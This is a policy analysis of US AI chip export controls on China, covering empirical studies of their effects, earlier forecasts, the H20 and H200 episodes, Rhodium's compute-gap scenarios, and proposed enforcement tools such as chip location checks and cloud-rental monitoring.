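Studies of the Entity List give conflicting results. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched Chinese firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with similar unlisted ones. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, which suggests that listing hurt them by cutting off collaborators, either as well as or instead of components. Firms in fields that supply technology to the listed firms' fields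 filed slightly more patents, as did the suppliers that Liu and colleagues studied.

Using company accounts from 2012 to 2024, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimate in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that listing cut a firm's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%, without making it much more likely to fail. They also cite four studies in which listed firms became more innovative, the opposite of what Cao and colleagues found. The fall in revenue may overstate the damage to China as a whole, because a listed firm can move business to an unlisted related company. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how often this happens.

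Trade data relate more closely to the AI chip rules. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024 to study four rounds of controls. American chip exports to China fell by 21%, about the same effect as an export tax of 4% to 7%. American exports of chipmaking equipment did not clearly fall, while other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66%.

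The equipment result is good evidence of leakage. The chip result is harder to apply to AI, because trade categories mix AI chips with ordinary ones, and Nvidia's chips usually go straight from Taiwan to China without counting as American exports. Taiwan was the only other exporter in the study whose sales of chips and equipment to China fell.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often programmers copied software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website, around four American policy dates. Copying of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among users they classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. They suggest that restrictions push Chinese developers towards open models, which no foreign company can withdraw.

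The classification is very crude. The researchers counted activity before 18:00 as Chinese and later activity as American. GitHub's public records use universal time, so "Chinese" activity would include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. One of the four dates also marks the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidised American factories. The researchers also found that Chinese papers on saving compute increased relative to American ones after 2022, but they compared numbers of papers, which would rise if Chinese AI research grew in general.

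None of these studies estimates how much later a Chinese model appeared because of the controls. The main obstacle is that the October 2022 rules covered all of China, so no Chinese AI developers were outside them to serve as a comparison group. A better study would compare developers with different levels of exposure to the controls, measured, for example, by how much each relied on a chip that suddenly became unavailable.

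### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Forecasts are useful here because they record what someone expected before the outcome was known. RAND predicted in the spring of 2025 that China would "likely match" American models that year. China didn't, at least on Epoch AI's index, so RAND underestimated the lag. RAND's main argument, that a shortage of compute limits how widely China can use AI, doesn't depend on that prediction.

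The AI Futures Project forecast a lag of three to six months through 2028. Measurements in 2026 mostly fall between two and eight months, so the forecast has done well so far. But it assumed that China would begin concentrating its compute in one national project in 2026, and the leading Chinese models that year came from rival companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The forecast may therefore be right for the wrong reason, which weakens it as support for the group's view that compute decides the race.

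Epoch AI's data from January 2025 showed training compute growing 2.9 times a year for top Chinese models and 4.8 times a year for non-Chinese models. If the Chinese trend continued, China would take about two years to reach the level other countries had already reached. Later models provide a rough check on the Chinese growth rate. Training compute grew about 3.5 times a year from DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, but only about 1.8 times a year from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in September 2025 to Kimi K3. The 2.9 rate lies between the two, and the estimates are too uncertain to support a firmer conclusion.

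CSIS's near-term forecast that China could match the largest American clusters looks doubtful. CSIS meant clusters of 100,000 chips, growing to several hundred thousand, while the largest cluster a Chinese developer has reportedly used for a single model had about 50,000 much weaker chips. China might have larger, undisclosed clusters.

### The H20 and H200 as experiments

Sudden policy changes offer another way to estimate the counterfactual, if chip supply changes quickly and for reasons unrelated to how well Chinese developers are doing. Two changes since 2025 looked promising.

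The April 2025 ban on the H20 removed a large supply of chips with little warning. AI Frontiers reports that China legally imported about a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips in 2024. If they were all H20s, a year without them would cost China:

- in arithmetic power: 1 million × 2,368 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 150,000 H100s
- in memory bandwidth: 1 million × 4.0 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.2 million H100s

The ban should therefore have done much more damage to inference than to pre-training. If the controls now constrain Chinese AI companies, we should see higher prices and tighter limits on their services from mid-2025, especially at companies that relied on H20s. Z.ai's price rise in February 2026 fits this prediction, but demand for a popular new model could explain it equally well.

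If shortages had eased after the US reversed the ban in July 2025, that would have been strong evidence that the ban caused them. But the Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the chips, so supply never recovered.

Allowing H200 sales to China in January 2026 was a bigger change on paper. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that it reduced the performance gap between the best chips and those China is allowed to buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. They also find that the speed of Nvidia's best chips doubles every 1.43 years. At that pace, the change cut China's lag in chips from about six and a half years to about two and a half.

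AI Frontiers estimated that the rule could allow up to two million H200 sales, which would have more than doubled the supply Huawei could provide in 2026. But very few H200s arrived, so the episode gives almost no evidence of how they would affect Chinese AI. Researchers who measured the effect from the date of the rule and ignored deliveries might wrongly conclude that better chips make no difference.

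### What to expect by late 2027

The November 2026 rule on remote access is a better experiment because it affects Chinese developers unequally. Those that rent chips abroad could lose them after the February 2027 deadline, while those that own theirs should lose much less. The comparison would be:

effect = change for developers that lost rented chips − change for developers that didn't

If the first group's lag grew from six months to ten while the second group's grew from six to eight, the estimated effect would be two months.

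Even strong supporters of the rule shouldn't expect much more than that so soon. If the rule removes a quarter of Chinese firms' compute, a sixfold gap becomes eightfold, and the formula gives an extra lag of 1.5 months if *g* is 10, or 2.5 months if *g* is 4. The size of training runs and the price of renting chips should respond sooner and more clearly than the lag.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. Models released in the spring of 2027 may have been trained on chips that their developers rented before the rule, so a fair test should use training runs that began after February.

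| Hypothesis | What to expect by late 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding now | Developers that lost chips train smaller models, or release them later, than those that didn't; renting a chip costs more in China relative to prices abroad | The developers lose a large share of their compute, and their models and prices stay on trend |
| Binding later | Little difference in 2027's models, but developers that lost chips postpone or shrink their next and largest runs | They start runs as large as the biggest American ones, on time |
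| No effect | Both groups keep to their earlier trends | The groups diverge soon after the loss of chips |
| Counterproductive | Developers that lost chips improve their efficiency faster than the rest, and orders and investment for Chinese chips rise above earlier plans | Those developers fall behind, and Chinese chip output grows no faster than forecasters expected before the rule |

Supporters of strict controls should mostly expect one of the first two outcomes, and critics one of the last two. The counterproductive case is the hardest to judge by late 2027, because Chinese factories are already near capacity and new ones take years to build. Rising orders without rising output wouldn't be enough to show that the controls are counterproductive.

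All of this depends on whether the developers actually lose their chips, which outsiders will struggle to check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) says the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive. Company accounts may help a little. When MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong, they disclosed their spending on research compute, which let Epoch AI separate the cost of final training runs from the cost of experiments.

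The two groups of developers will also affect each other. If ByteDance loses chips in Malaysia, it may try to rent more in China, which would raise prices for companies that never rented abroad. The rule would then hurt both groups, and the difference between them would understate the harm. Each group has only a handful of large developers, so one failed training run could also change the result. A trade deal that relaxed the rule in mid-2027 would cut the test short, though developers suddenly regaining access to rented chips abroad would provide a second test.

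## Whether stricter or looser controls would do better

Congress and BIS have to decide now, largely on forecasts, whether to tighten or loosen the controls, because they can't wait until late 2027 for better evidence. Premise 3 of the "messy middle" argument is that either change would improve on the present policy. The case for each depends heavily on how soon AI will speed up its own development.

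### The case for strict enforcement

McGuire argues that computing power is the one part of AI in which the United States clearly leads. In his view, China is equal or better in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so selling it chips would give away that lead. Feith also expects computing power to be decisive.

In December 2025 McGuire estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could produce in a single year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared them equally, each could build a data centre with 750,000 H200s, nearly three times as powerful as the largest one then operating.

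Very few H200s arrived, because Beijing restricted purchases. McGuire had called its earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Beijing's restrictions on the much better H200 count against that explanation, unless it is holding out for Blackwell. His estimate still shows what could happen if Beijing changed its mind while the licences remained available.

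Anthropic argues, as Rhodium Group describes it, that the United States has a limited period in which to use its compute lead before AI models can build their successors without human help, and that the first country to reach that point could then widen its lead. Anthropic also wants limits on the speed of frontier development, for safety, and thinks the United States can slow down only if China does too. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in strict controls, just as Nvidia has one in loose controls.

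Faster progress doesn't automatically make a compute lead more valuable. The formula in the previous section puts a rival with a twelfth of the leader's compute 13 months behind if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but only 6.5 months behind if it grows a hundredfold. That assumes both sides share the gains from better methods. Anthropic's argument is much stronger if the leader can keep its methods secret, because a company with more chips could then run more AI systems as researchers and be the only one to benefit from their discoveries. Chip controls would therefore be more valuable if American companies also prevented distillation and theft.

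The same formula suggests that doubling the compute gap would add about four to six months to China's lag. American developers are already ahead, so they could reach a threshold first without those months, but they would need them to turn a narrow lead into a lasting one or to use some of the lead for safety work.

### The case for selling

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) accepts that a strict blockade could make sense if superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at all mental tasks, were close. Delaying China by a few years might then give the United States a permanent advantage. But the commentary says that AI progress has plateaued and that the leading models have become hard to tell apart. On that view, controls shut American firms out of the high end of the world's largest chip market and bring the United States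 little benefit.

AI progress since then contradicts the idea of a plateau. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the commentary. A few months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had roughly four times the odds of solving a given task, by CAISI's scores. The commentary also says Z.ai relied entirely on Chinese chips for GLM-5, but Z.ai's technical report doesn't support that claim.

However, rapid progress doesn't prove that a decisive threshold is near. Rhodium says that models can't yet build their successors without help but "may be nearing" that point. Someone who expects progress to be fast but gradual, as Jensen Huang does, can still argue that a few months' delay is worth little.

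Huang's other argument is that sales keep China dependent on American technology, while tighter controls speed up its self-reliance. That argument holds only if Chinese developers keep preferring Nvidia and Beijing lets them buy. Rhodium Group found in July 2025 that developers did prefer Nvidia, because its CUDA software was much easier to use than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. But Huawei was reportedly building software that would let CUDA programs run on its Ascend chips. It had used a similar approach in phones, where HarmonyOS ran Android apps until developers had written enough HarmonyOS apps for Huawei to drop Android.

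Beijing has also intervened in developers' choice of chips. In 2024 it introduced energy-efficiency rules that technically excluded the H20, but companies kept buying it. From August 2025 it discouraged purchases directly.

Dependence is also hard to use as leverage. Washington gains influence only if it can threaten to withhold chips, but every threat gives Chinese companies another reason to switch suppliers, as the H20 ban of April 2025 did. Meanwhile, the chips help China pursue its AI goals. Rhodium points to Beijing's "AI+" programmes, which aim to spread AI through almost every industry, especially manufacturing and logistics. That requires a great deal of inference, which is what the H20 does best.

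Supporters of sales add that Chinese revenue funds American research, an argument that at present fits smaller chip firms better than Nvidia.

The two cases make different assumptions:

| Subject | Strict enforcement assumes | Selling assumes | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | AI will soon speed up its own development, and a lead of months will matter | Progress is gradual, and a few months matter little | Progress is fast; nobody knows whether a decisive threshold is near |
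| Substitutes | Chinese factories can't replace the missing chips for years | Chinese chips will fill the market if American ones are absent | Chinese output is rising but falls well short of demand |
| Beijing's choices | Beijing will seek self-reliance anyway, and its retaliation will be bearable | Beijing will let companies keep buying American chips | Beijing restricted the H20 and the H200, and has threatened wide limits on rare earths |

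### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium estimated how two policies would change the compute gap by 2030. Under the "transactional" policy, US cloud companies would rent American compute to Chinese firms. The other policy is strict enforcement, including withdrawal of the H200 licences. Rhodium combined each policy with a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip production. The last column converts its 2030 gaps into percentages.

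| Policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Chinese compute as a share of American, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak | 7 times | 5 times | 20% |
| Transactional | Strong | 7 times | 3 times | 33% |
| Strict | Weak | 12 times | 17 times | 6% |
| Strict | Strong | 12 times | 5 times | 20% |

The range is much wider under strict enforcement because Chinese firms would then depend almost entirely on Chinese chips. Their total computing power would vary severalfold depending on how well Chinese factories did. If the firms could also rent American chips, the total would vary by a smaller proportion.

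In absolute terms, though, Chinese production matters about equally under both policies. If American compute in 2030 is 100 in every case, strong production adds:

- under strict enforcement: 20 − 6 = 14
- under the transactional policy: 33 − 20 = 13

Access to American compute under the transactional policy is also worth about 14 if Chinese production is weak and 13 if it is strong. These figures are rough because Rhodium rounds its gaps and American compute might differ between the scenarios. They suggest holding back Chinese chipmaking would matter about as much by 2030 as cutting off American chips.

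Strict enforcement leaves the larger gap whether Chinese production is weak (17 times instead of 5) or strong (5 times instead of 3). The transactional policy can match it only if the choice of policy changes Chinese production. If strict enforcement led to strong production and the transactional policy kept production weak, the gap would be 5 times under both. The dependence argument therefore holds only if American policy has a very large effect on Chinese factories, which is doubtful in the next few years because they already sell nearly everything they can make.

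Rhodium's figures for 2027 give premise 3 some support. Without tighter enforcement the gap would be sixfold, so both policies would do better than the present one on this measure, probably because both would start by closing the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental. But the difference between six and seven is small for a forecast. The transactional policy would also allow supervised access and block other routes, so it is a better-organised form of partial restriction rather than the free trade that critics of the controls usually have in mind.

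The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, modelled something closer to open sales. It estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. If Nvidia could sell the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for China, the advantage would fall below four times. IFP's figures differ more between the two scenarios than Rhodium's do, partly because IFP counts only one year's new chips, while Rhodium includes chips already installed.

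### The tools each policy needs

Strict enforcement depends partly on Congress. On 8 December 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the text includes language from three chip bills. The House could vote on it that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026).

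The measures had good prospects. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed them five days earlier, and his was the last approval the negotiators needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Beijing had already called the measures a threat to global supply chains in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

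| Tool | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | In the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Check that exported chips stay where they should be | In the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Bring allies' controls on chipmaking machines into line with American ones | In the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to the remote use of chips | Pending, outside the three bills |
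| Licensed rental through US cloud companies | Let Chinese firms use American chips under supervision | Possible under the November rule, case by case |

Even if the defence bill passes, it won't amount to Rhodium's strict scenario, because a ban on Blackwell-class chips doesn't by itself withdraw the licences for the weaker H200.

**Location checks.** The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including inspections and signals from the chip itself. In one kind of signal check, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so:

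maximum distance = time for the round trip × signal speed ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within four milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor but not in China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because networks cause delays too. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline so that it never replies. Officials would then know which chip to look for, but not where it is. Someone in China could also remotely use a chip that is in a permitted location.

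The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

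Inspections are technically simpler but easier to cheat. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text called for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, so an owner could prepare for them, as prosecutors say the defendants in the Super Micro case did with dummy servers. The text also gave Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, so the requirement might have little effect before 2028.

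Renting out chips is easier to control than selling them, because a cloud company can see who its customers are and cut them off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or restrict the use of AI chips. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected. Using such data together with signals such as power use, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and customers can also divide a job among several companies.

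Meters inside the chips could count calculations directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A rental policy that began in 2027 would therefore rely mostly on cloud companies' records and identity checks. Those companies would have to screen determined customers, since the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that at least 11 Chinese entities with links to the state have sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services.

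The Remote Access Security Act would cover the remote use itself. It therefore matters most for operators that have little to fear from the November rule because they already have all the chips they want.

If holding back Chinese chip production matters as much as Rhodium's figures suggest, the MATCH Act could be as important as the bills on AI chips. Rhodium noted in 2025 that ASML and Tokyo Electron were still servicing chipmaking machines that SMIC used for advanced chips. A ban on servicing could reduce the output of machines already in China as their parts wear out, which a ban on new machines would not do. BIS had considered using the foreign direct product rule to impose a servicing ban on Japanese and Dutch firms. Compelling allies may be quicker than persuading them, but it could make them less willing to help with later rules.

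Both of Rhodium's policies would give BIS more work. It already has to assess H200 sales, large rentals and chip exports to five more countries, and the Chip Security Act would add location checks. BIS took about two years to go from investigating Megaspeed to listing it. Some of the delay was apparently political, so more staff alone wouldn't have prevented all of it. But slow licensing decisions would delay lawful purchases even if officials had no wish to block them.

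### The case for a deliberate middle

A government could also choose partial restriction on purpose and design it better. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, so he wants targeted limits and sustained investment in American innovation. Such a policy might delay China while losing fewer sales and provoking less retaliation than a full ban. It is also a hedge for someone who doesn't know whether a decisive threshold is near.

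One design is a sliding threshold, which would allow better chips over time. Without one, a partial policy slowly turns into a strict one. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, the 3.54-fold gap that the January 2026 rule left would double every 1.43 years under a fixed limit, so two years later it would be:

3.54 × 2^(2 ÷ 1.43) ≈ 9.3 times

The Trump administration's version of the threshold would follow Huawei's progress. This would give Beijing the incentive Rhodium warned about, to improve Chinese chips in order to loosen American controls. A threshold that stayed, for example, two and a half years behind Nvidia's best chip would avoid that incentive. But if Huawei overtook that threshold, American firms would lose sales without denying China better chips than it could make itself.

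A limit on chip quality also needs a limit on quantity, because a company with enough money could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, and thought Chinese state subsidies could easily cover the difference. The H200 rule caps volume, but the cap rises with American sales, so in a boom it may allow more chips than intended.

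Another design is to rent China compute instead of selling it chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, defends this use of data centres in Malaysia as part of a system that the US government chose "for good reasons". American firms earn money, the chips stay outside China, and Washington can cut off access at once if relations worsen, whereas Chinese firms would keep any chips they had bought.

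Until a rental ended, Chinese customers could train on Blackwells, which they can't buy. Ending it would stop further training, but they would keep the models they had already trained. A limit on each customer's total compute would help, but only if cloud companies shared enough information to detect customers who rented from several of them. Beijing could also discourage renting, as it did purchases, though it evidently allowed a great deal of renting before November 2026.

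Frequent rule changes could undermine either design. A data centre takes years to build and pay for, and Washington changed course at least four times in the 20 months to November 2026. Operators will charge more to cover the risk of another change, or stay away. Washington could reduce that risk by publishing its formula and review dates in advance, though it would then have less to offer or threaten in trade talks.

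The AI Overwatch Act would provide some stability by fixing the limit on Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. But Nvidia's best chips double in speed in about that time, so by then Blackwell would no longer be near the frontier, and Congress would have to decide whether to move the limit.
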